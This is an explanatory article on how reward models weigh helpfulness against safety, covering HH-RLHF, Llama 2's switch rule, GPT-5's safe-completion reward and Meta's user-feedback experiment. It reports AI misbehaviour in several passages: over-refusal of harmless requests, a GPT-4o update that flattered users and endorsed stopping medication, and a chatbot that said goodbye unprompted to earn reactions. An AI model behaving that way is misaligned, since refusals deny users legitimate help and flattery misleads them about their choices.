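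The resulting dataset, known as HH-RLHF, has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If a helpfulness rater asked how to pick a lock, she would probably choose the response with the clearer instructions, while a red-teamer who asked the same question would mark that response as the more harmful one. Both would be doing their job correctly, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the responses, so it has to infer from the conversation which job the rater had.

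Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. The conflict also affected the chatbots they trained. Some early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. A chatbot can get a very good score on red-teaming prompts with a response like "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than giving good help.

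The way the developers collected the data made this worse. Red-teamers chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there, so the data contained few very good responses to harmful requests. Such a response might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. The developers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and they recommended having raters choose the best response instead of the worst in future.

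Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the responses labelled as more harmless in the dataset and found few good examples. Only 11.8% refused the request for safety reasons or helpfully explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative. A reward model that learned these labels perfectly would often prefer a failed response over a harmful one.

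### Mixing the two kinds of comparison

Bai and colleagues tested whether one reward model could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness by varying the share of helpfulness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, keeping the total at 42,000. They used models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Larger models learned both goals better and depended less on the exact mix. In another experiment, they made errors on harmlessness count ten times as much as before. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

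They suggest that the reward model in effect classifies the prompt first and then scores the response by the standard for that class. Larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They measured how unusual the model's internal activations on a prompt were compared with those on ordinary helpfulness prompts, and this measure separated red-teaming prompts better in larger models.

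This kind of classification can go wrong if the model relies on superficial cues. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in harmlessness prompts than in helpfulness prompts. When they trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on the data, the models became more overcautious for some demographic groups than for others.

Some goals don't conflict like this. When Bai and colleagues mixed the dataset with comparisons of summaries, large reward models that gave each response a single score did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone. This may be because raters who judge summaries want nothing that the other raters penalise.

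### Fifty-four small reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked inside reward models for the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset that others had used, by their count, to train more than 500 public reward models. For each of three sizes of SmolLM2 and three sizes of GPT-2, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They did this with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models. They tested the models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three public collections.

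| Task | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% | 0.96 |
| Factuality | 27.7% | 32.5% | 27.2% | 0.40 |
| Focus | 20.6% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Dangerous requests to refuse | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% | 0.43 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% | 0.86 |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% | 0.68 |

AlpacaEval Hard pairs a strong chatbot's responses to ordinary instructions with a weaker one's. Factuality and Focus come from RewardBench 2, where the reward model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing would get 25%. Factuality tests whether the model detects errors, and Focus tests whether it prefers responses that stay on the question. XSTest mixes requests that a chatbot should refuse with safe ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process.

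The last column is what Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioural retention. They take all the items that at least one of the two specialist models scored correctly, and ask what share of them the mixed model also scored correctly:

Retention = |M ∩ (H ∪ S)| / |H ∪ S|

Here H, S and M are the sets of items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models got right. If 80 items are in H or S (or both) and 44 of those are also in M, retention is 44/80 = 0.55. Average retention was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. It was high on AlpacaEval and some simple refusals, and much lower on subtler tests such as Factuality and Focus. The paper concludes that joint training preserves coarse behaviour but degrades finer skills.

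These figures are less damaging than they look. If three models guess at random between two responses, at least one of the first two will be right on 75% of the items, and the third will be right on half of those. Retention is then 0.5, even though no model has learned or lost anything. More generally, if the mixed model's successes are unrelated to the specialists', retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. In most rows of the table, retention and accuracy are close. Averaged over all tasks, the mixed models' accuracy was about 50% on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness, not far below the retention figures.

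The low retention on Factuality is particularly weak evidence that mixing destroyed a skill, because neither specialist did much better than guessing. Their training data may be the reason. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and report that the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

### What the mixed models learned

On helpfulness tasks, the helpful-only models averaged 51% accuracy, the mixed models 50% and the harmless-only models 44%. On harmlessness tasks, the averages were 31%, 61% and 71%, respectively. Mixing therefore lowered accuracy by about 1 point on helpfulness and about 10 points on harmlessness.

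The training mix may explain why the loss was so one-sided. Tanwar and Atanasova list a training set of 161,000 pairs, about the size of the full HH-RLHF dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues found that about 73% of that dataset concerns helpfulness, so the mixed models probably saw nearly three helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison. Earlier experiments by Bai and colleagues suggest that, at least for small models, an even mix might have moved the loss towards helpfulness.

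On XSTest, the harmless-only models scored the refusal higher almost every time, whether or not the request was dangerous, and the helpful-only models nearly always scored the compliant response higher. If the two halves of the test count equally, the harmless-only models were right 52% of the time and the helpful-only models 51%, close to chance. Only the mixed models, at 75%, had learned to distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones, and they did so with one score per response.

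Unexpectedly, harmless-only models beat helpful-only models on several helpfulness tests. The largest differences were on LLMBar's adversarial tasks, where one response looks impressive but does not follow the instruction. On one of these tasks, the harmless-only models scored 74%, compared with 23% for the helpful-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model less likely to favor superficially helpful responses.

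The harmless-only models may simply have scored impressive responses lower in general. Their accuracy of only 16% on AlpacaEval Hard, far below the 50% expected from guessing, suggests this. The same tendency would help on LLMBar's four adversarial tasks, where the more impressive response is the worse one. Helpful-only models would also have done well on those tasks if they had always chosen the response they scored lower. They would have got between 59% and 79%, and beaten the harmless-only models on three of the four. High accuracy on these tasks is therefore not enough to show that a reward model is robust.

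### Switching neurons off

To find out where the two goals conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova examined individual neurons. They ran each specialist on data for its own goal and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. Then they set those neurons' activations to zero and repeated the tests.

Without its selected neurons, the harmless-only model lost about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpful-only model lost about 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. In the paper's interpretation, the neurons support their own model's goal and inhibit the other. The effect varied a lot between models. The harmless-only version of the largest SmolLM2 lost 24 points on harmlessness tasks, while the harmless-only version of the largest GPT-2 hardly changed.

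The losses show that these neurons matter, since switching off randomly chosen neurons did less damage. The gains are only weak evidence of inhibition, because each specialist began far below chance on many of the other goal's tasks, and any damage that made its choices more random would have raised its accuracy there. The results fit this explanation closely. RewardBench, one of the three test collections, has 17 tasks with two responses per item, and switching off the neurons moved 33 of the two specialists' 34 results closer to 50%. The exception went from 49.4% to 50.9%.

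About 50% of the neurons selected for helpfulness or harmlessness were selected for both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, whereas switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered them by at most 1.2. The shared set was probably larger, since a 50% overlap between two sets of equal size means twice as many shared neurons as neurons specific to either goal. But this difference in size is unlikely to fully explain the effect on harmlessness, which was more than eight times as large.

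Shared neurons could be useful for both goals, like a neuron that detects whether a response answers the question. They could also cause interference, if the two goals require different behavior from the same neurons. To distinguish these possibilities, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpful-only model into the mixed model and recorded whether accuracy on each task rose or fell. They did the same with activations from the harmless-only model. A task scored +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had any effect.

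On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.5 for the shared neurons and about +0.4 for randomly chosen ones, which is evidence of interference. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, which is little sign of a conflict. The evidence of interference therefore comes mainly from eight harmlessness tasks, several of them about whether to refuse, where the two specialists had learned nearly opposite behaviors. The measure also ignores the size of each change.

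### Small networks and conflicting labels

Within the SmolLM2 family, the mixed models' deficit on harmlessness tasks almost disappeared as the models grew. If the deficit arose because a single number can't represent both goals, a larger network with the same kind of output should not have reduced it.

| Reward model | Harmless-only | Mixed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 69.3% | 50.7% | 18.6 |
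| SmolLM2, 360 million | 71.1% | 62.8% | 8.3 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 72.5% | 72.1% | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 small | 70.5% | 57.3% | 13.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.0% | 61.9% | 9.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.5% | 58.9% | 11.6 |

The GPT-2 models show no such trend. They date from 2019 and were trained on far less text than SmolLM2, so general ability may matter more than the number of parameters. Despite the near-tie at 1.7 billion parameters, scores differed widely between tasks. On a set of questions that chatbots should not answer, the mixed model got 41% and the harmless-only model got 92%. The mixed model made up for this on the safe requests in XSTest, where it got 68% and the harmless-only model got 4%. The best mixed model no longer did worse overall, but it still misjudged many prompts.

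All 54 models are very small by current standards, partly because Tanwar and Atanasova retrained every parameter to keep the internal analysis clean. Bai and colleagues had warned that conclusions from small models alone could be wrong for larger ones, and their results on models of up to 52 billion parameters point the same way as the SmolLM2 results. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* offers less direct support. In that 2025 paper, one network produced both a single score and separate ratings of several qualities, and training the two outputs together improved both. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. Sharing a network evidently doesn't always hurt performance, though these two outputs did not have opposing goals.

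A larger reward model doesn't help when raters with different instructions give opposite labels to the same comparison, as in the lock example. Suppose 90% of helpfulness raters prefer the lock instructions to a refusal, and 90% of the red-teamers' labels favour the refusal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal score gap would be 2.2 in favour of the lock instructions if the reward model were trained only on the helpfulness labels, and 2.2 in favour of the refusal if it were trained only on the red-teamers' labels. If three quarters of the labels come from helpfulness raters and the rest from red-teamers, the lock instructions win 70% of the comparisons and the best gap is 0.85. No network can fit the labels better unless its input includes which instructions each rater followed. A model with two outputs could keep both gaps, but someone would still have to decide which output to use.

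This may be one reason, though probably not the only one, why the mixed models' scores in Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments were closer to zero than the specialists', even where the mixed models ranked the responses correctly. Conflicting labels alone would shrink the gaps between scores only as much as the disagreement warranted, but Bai and colleagues found that their mixed reward models were slightly underconfident, meaning that raters agreed with them more often than the gaps predicted. Identical prompts with opposite labels may also be rare in HH-RLHF, because its two parts cover mostly different topics, such as cooking and holidays in one and piracy and alcohol in the other.

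Developers can also change the labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier chatbot to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. They kept the human labels for helpfulness but had a language model label harmlessness by choosing which response better followed a written principle. They then trained one reward model on both sets of labels, so each response still received a single score. At 52 billion parameters, the resulting chatbots were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on human labels for both, and they explained their objections instead of being evasive. The new labels may not fully account for these results, since the researchers also first trained the chatbots on their own revisions of harmful responses, and told the people judging the results to prefer the less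 evasive of two equally harmless responses.

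## Combining separate scores in Llama 2, GPT-4o and GPT-5

A developer can keep contradictory labels apart by training one reward model on helpfulness and another on safety. But ordinary reinforcement learning requires one number per response, so the developer needs a rule for combining the two scores, a step researchers call scalarisation. When the reward models rank two responses differently, the rule determines how much safety can be traded for a given gain in helpfulness.

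Suppose a user asks how Ponzi schemes work and how people set them up. Response A answers in full, including how organisers win over the first investors. Response B says only that such schemes pay earlier investors with later investors' money, and warns that they are illegal. The helpfulness model gives A 1.0 and B 0.3, and the safety model gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. The simplest rule is to average the two scores, which puts A ahead, 0.60 to 0.55. B would win if safety had more than about 0.54 of the weight. The developer can't work out from these four scores whether safety's weight should be 0.50 or 0.55.

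### Llama 2's switch

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained a family of chatbots with two reward models. Raters supplied about 1.4 million comparisons, using separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. The developers expected the task to be harder for a single reward model, which would have to tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones as well as good responses from bad ones. The helpfulness model was the more accurate of the two on helpfulness comparisons, and the safety model was more accurate on safety comparisons. The figures in brackets are for pairs where the rater called one response "significantly better".

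| Reward model | Accuracy on safety pairs | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% (94.3%) | 56.2% (64.6%) |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% (89.9%) | 63.2% (80.7%) |

These results are weak evidence for using separate models. The helpfulness model's training data also included safety comparisons, so it was in effect a mixed model, and it came within 2 points of the safety model on safety pairs. The safety model had only 10% helpfulness data and did much worse on helpfulness pairs.

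The appendix has more direct evidence that the two scores conflict. One real response, which explained how Ponzi schemes work and how organisers set them up, scored 0.98 for helpfulness but 0.21 for safety. Another, which refused to help a user sell cars that don't run, scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Touvron and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the conflict, so the examples don't show how common it is.

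Instead of averaging the scores, the developers used one or the other:

R(x, y) = R_safety(x, y) if x has a safety tag or R_safety(x, y) < 0.15

R(x, y) = R_helpfulness(x, y) otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might elicit unsafe responses, so the rule explicitly depends on the type of prompt. If the Ponzi question is tagged, B scores higher, 0.8 to 0.2. If it isn't tagged, both responses clear the threshold of 0.15, and A scores higher, 1.0 to 0.3. Before training on these scores, the developers converted them to log-odds and whitened them, which usually means shifting and rescaling them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Neither step changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher.

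The threshold is a backup for prompts without a tag. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses but also flag more safe ones. At 0.25, for example, it would catch response A even without a tag. A would then score 0.2 and lose to B's 0.3. Choosing 0.15 therefore involves a judgement about how many wrongly flagged safe responses are acceptable for each additional unsafe response caught.

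The rule can also rank an unsafe response above a safe one. A response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05. Such cases may be rare, but a developer could prevent them by giving every response below the threshold a reward lower than any possible helpfulness score.

A wrong tag would be more serious, because training would then ignore helpfulness on that prompt and a refusal could score as well as a good answer. Many harmless requests sound dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. In a separate experiment, Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the safety examples from none to about 100,000. Average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed level, but the chatbot refused legitimate requests more often. These refusals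 remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 prompts designed to sound dangerous. The experiment varied the amount of safety data, not the tags, but it shows that average helpfulness can stay level while responses to one kind of prompt get worse.

### Thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once. They cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published principles (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI did not publish the weights or the formula.

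On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists reports that it praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

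Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data.

A small change in weights can reverse a weighted sum's ranking in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest criticism of a business plan at 0.7 and a flattering response at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.3, the criticism scores higher, 0.82 to 0.77. If the thumbs weight rises to 0.5, the flattery scores higher, 0.95 to 0.90. If the two responses are equally likely at first and the penalty β is 0.02, then under the exact solution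 the trained policy flatters 8% of the time at the lower weight and 92% at the higher one.

OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a trial that compares two versions on real users) seemed to like it, and the company decided to launch it. The users' approval was weak evidence because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test even if it has not become more useful.

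Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It also acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week, and promised a choice of several.

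For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI added a score for sycophancy and used it as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model 0.052. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. The results suggest that developers can reduce a fault once they measure it, but OpenAI could add this score only after it had noticed the sycophancy.

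### Love reactions at Meta

Meta tested a similar signal under more controlled conditions and published the weights it gave that signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues used Love reactions, the heart emojis that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a response. Users gave one to about 0.1% of responses. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on this reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

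| Version | Weights (helpfulness, safety, Love) | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 0.1% of responses to 0.128%. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbots' most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

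The chatbots said "bye" more often because users tend to give Love reactions at the end of a conversation. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a Love reaction. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not asked to leave. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

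The reward model predicted Love reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores for ten earlier chatbots and the rates of Love reactions they received from users. But a Love reaction is an imperfect sign of a good response. Users also seldom give Love reactions to refusals, so the reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data helped only a little. The developers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell in both new versions.

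Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts, so the weights mixed three training tasks instead of adding up three scores for the same response. If the weights set each task's share of training, helpfulness fell from 70% of training to 64% in the moderate version and 54% in the aggressive one, even though its weight stayed at 0.7. ChatGPT's primary signal may have lost influence in a similar way when OpenAI added new signals, but OpenAI hasn't given enough detail to tell.

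The researchers claim in their introduction that the increase of up to 28% came while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness. They call the moderate version a healthy balance. The experiment measured the trade-off, but it couldn't show whether 9.7% more hearts are worth a 4% lower helpfulness score. Han and colleagues also suggest counting the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high. "Bye" would then score well at the natural end of a conversation but not in the middle.

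### GPT-5's product

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule OpenAI used for safety-related prompts in GPT-5. The company had trained earlier models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. One of those models, o3, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that was worded more suspiciously.

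The new method, called safe-completion training, rewards the response according to its own safety and helpfulness:

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 if the response complies fully with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. For the Ponzi question, multiplying the two scores gives 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 for A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for B, so B scores higher.

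The helpfulness score combines direct and indirect helpfulness. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's underlying goals and well-being in another way, such as by explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. A response that does very well on either can get a high h, so an excellent refusal can score as well as an excellent answer. If B also explained how to recognise a Ponzi scheme and report it, its h might rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and its reward from 0.24 to 0.56.

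The prompt still influences the reward. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, with its own written standard for a safe response. The illicit behaviour policy also requires the model to refuse a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if it could give the same general information to someone else. The same text can therefore get a high s on one prompt and a low s on another. This serves a similar purpose to Llama 2's tags, but it allows for degrees.

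Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and keeping everything else the same. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, with o3. Each model gave four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A language model judged whether each response was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts by apparent intent, labeling requests "dual-use" if they could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

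| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe responses, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | similar | slightly higher | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | similar | over 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

Part of the gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes from the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2, and concrete alternatives that serve the user's goal 3. Safe-completion training rewards the same advice and alternatives. In the controlled pair, however, the new version was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

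Human judgements are better evidence that people find the new responses more useful. The researchers showed responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour to reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion responses as safe and 87% of the others. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other response in 30%, and the rest were ties. When they weighed helpfulness against safety in a single choice, they again preferred safe-completions more often.

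The safe-completion models' failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, but the graded safety score could explain part of the difference. If s were always 0 or 1, every unsafe response would get the same reward, so training would not favor minor violations over severe ones.

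None of these experiments compares the product of h and s with another way of combining them. Even the controlled pair differed in more than the reward, because the safe-completion version first learned from examples of three kinds of response: full answers, high-level answers that left out dangerous details, and refusals with alternatives. Averaging the two scores might have worked as well with the same examples.

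### What each rule allows

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.24 | B |
| Llama 2's switch, ordinary prompt | 1.00 | 0.30 | A |
| Llama 2's switch, safety prompt | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |

The average trades helpfulness against safety at a fixed rate, so a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in safety. Enough helpfulness can therefore offset any violation, however severe. A response with perfect helpfulness and no safety scores 0.50, while a fairly safe response with h = 0.3 and s = 0.6 scores 0.45. Other weights would change the rate, but it would still be the same for every response.

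Under the product, the exchange rate depends on how safe and helpful the response already is. Starting from A, a small gain in safety offsets a loss of helpfulness five times as large, because h/s = 1.0/0.2. Starting from B, it offsets a loss only three eighths as large. Improving the lower score therefore raises the reward more than improving the higher one by the same amount. A severe violation always gets a reward of 0, however helpful the response is.

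A response with a minor safety violation can still outscore a fully compliant one. For example, a response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 scores 0.72, while a fully compliant one with h = 0.7 scores 0.7. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to make the model as helpful as possible while it adheres strictly to the safety policy, but the product alone does not enforce strict adherence. As with the safety-first formula, a model that occasionally gives a dangerous response can still have the highest average reward.

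Multiplying the two scores weights them implicitly. The logarithm of the product is log h + log s, a sum in which both qualities count equally. A developer who thought this gave safety too much influence could use h · s^0.8 instead, and A would then win by 0.28 to 0.25. Leaving the exponent at 1 is as much a judgement about priorities as setting the weights of an average to one half.

Under Llama 2's switch, a tiny gain in one quality can outweigh a large loss in the other. On an ordinary prompt, a response with helpfulness h = 0.51 and safety s = 0.16 beats one with h = 0.50 and perfect safety. On a safety prompt, a useless response with s = 0.81 beats a perfectly helpful one with s = 0.80. The rule suits prompts where only one quality matters, but on many prompts both do.

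One example is a request in the Llama 2 appendix for "hilariously spicy" jokes to use at a comedy roast, where people make fun of a guest. Touvron and colleagues give the scores of several responses, from chatbots trained on different amounts of safety data. Applying each rule to four of them gives the following results:

| Response | h | s | Average | Product | Switch, ordinary | Switch, safety |
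|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude joke about stupidity and the target's mother | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Joke about wrinkles, with a reminder to be kind | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.12 | **0.66** | 0.18 |
| Says it can't help, then offers two mild jokes | 0.48 | 0.91 | **0.70** | **0.44** | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Says it can't help and gives advice on humour | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.41 | **0.94** |

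The mild jokes score highest under both the average and the product. The switch instead selects the joke about wrinkles if the prompt has no tag, and the response without jokes if it has one. On this prompt, the tag matters more than the choice between averaging and multiplying.

The rules also require different properties of the scores. Comparisons determine each prompt's scores only up to an arbitrary constant. This doesn't affect which response has the higher average, because adding 0.5 to both safety scores would raise the averages for A and B equally. But it can affect the product, since A would then have the higher one, 0.70 to 0.39. The average depends instead on the units of the scores. Multiplying both safety scores by 1.5 would give B the higher average, 0.75 to 0.65, but would not change the order under the product.

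Multiplying scores therefore requires a meaningful zero, and applying a threshold requires meaningful levels. OpenAI's safety score has both in principle, because the company's written policy defines full compliance and severe violations. Llama 2's reward models learned from comparisons between responses, so the developers had to check the levels separately. They asked raters to grade individual responses on a seven-point scale and found that the reward scores matched these grades well overall.

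### Rewards for one kind of prompt

Llama 2's switch and GPT-5's safety reward both apply a particular standard to particular prompts. But all prompts train the same policy, so training on one kind can affect responses to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the developers used a separate reward to encourage its playful style. This reward unintentionally tended to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problem without those words.

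The developers had applied the reward only when the model was instructed to use the Nerdy personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. As training made these mentions more common with the Nerdy instructions, they also became more common without them, by almost the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread to responses without the instructions. Later training probably reinforced it, because the developers reused some of the model's own responses as examples.

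Goblins are a harmless example, and OpenAI inferred the cause from patterns in its training data instead of testing it by training a model without the reward. But the same thing could happen with qualities that matter more. A developer who rewards invention only on requests for poems would still have to test whether answers about dosages stay as literal as before.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins.

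## What an overall rating misses about factuality

A person's choice between two responses can reflect a factual error only if they notice the error and mind it enough to let it affect the choice. If people reliably preferred accurate responses, a score learned from their choices would already penalise false statements, and OpenAI wouldn't need its separate reward signal for correctness.

### Ten kinds of error

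*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early test of how well overall ratings reflect errors. It used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four language models and by humans for the same prompts. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten kinds of error: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual errors, misstatements of what the prompt said, and self-contradiction. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important.

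The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall rating from the errors and sets weak weights to zero. Each weight estimates how far the rating falls when an output contains that error. Refusals lowered ratings the most, far more than factual errors or misstatements of the prompt. Four kinds of error had a weight of zero, but they occurred in less than 1% of outputs, too few to show whether raters minded them.

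Raters may have cared more about factual errors than the low weight suggests. The regression could use only the errors that the other group of workers had marked, and those workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Factual errors are harder to spot because a reader has to know or look up the facts, while a refusal is obvious from the response. Random mistakes in marking a type of error tend to pull its weight towards zero.

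The workers' general impression of a response also seems to have influenced how they judged its facts. As an attention check, the researchers included some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant. They also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request.

### Confident mistakes

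In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models sound cautious or confident, or use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again checked the outputs for errors, and the researchers checked about 300 of them themselves to estimate the true error rates. The results below leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
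|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The confident outputs contained factual errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' own figures are rough, because they come from only about 60 outputs per instruction and the researchers knew what they were testing. Even so, sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between 2.2% and 24.6%.

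Overall ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68) and perceived complexity (0.53). The correlation with assertiveness could mean that a confident tone raises ratings, or that better responses sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with equal ratings. They call this evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness preliminary, because the models differed in other ways too.

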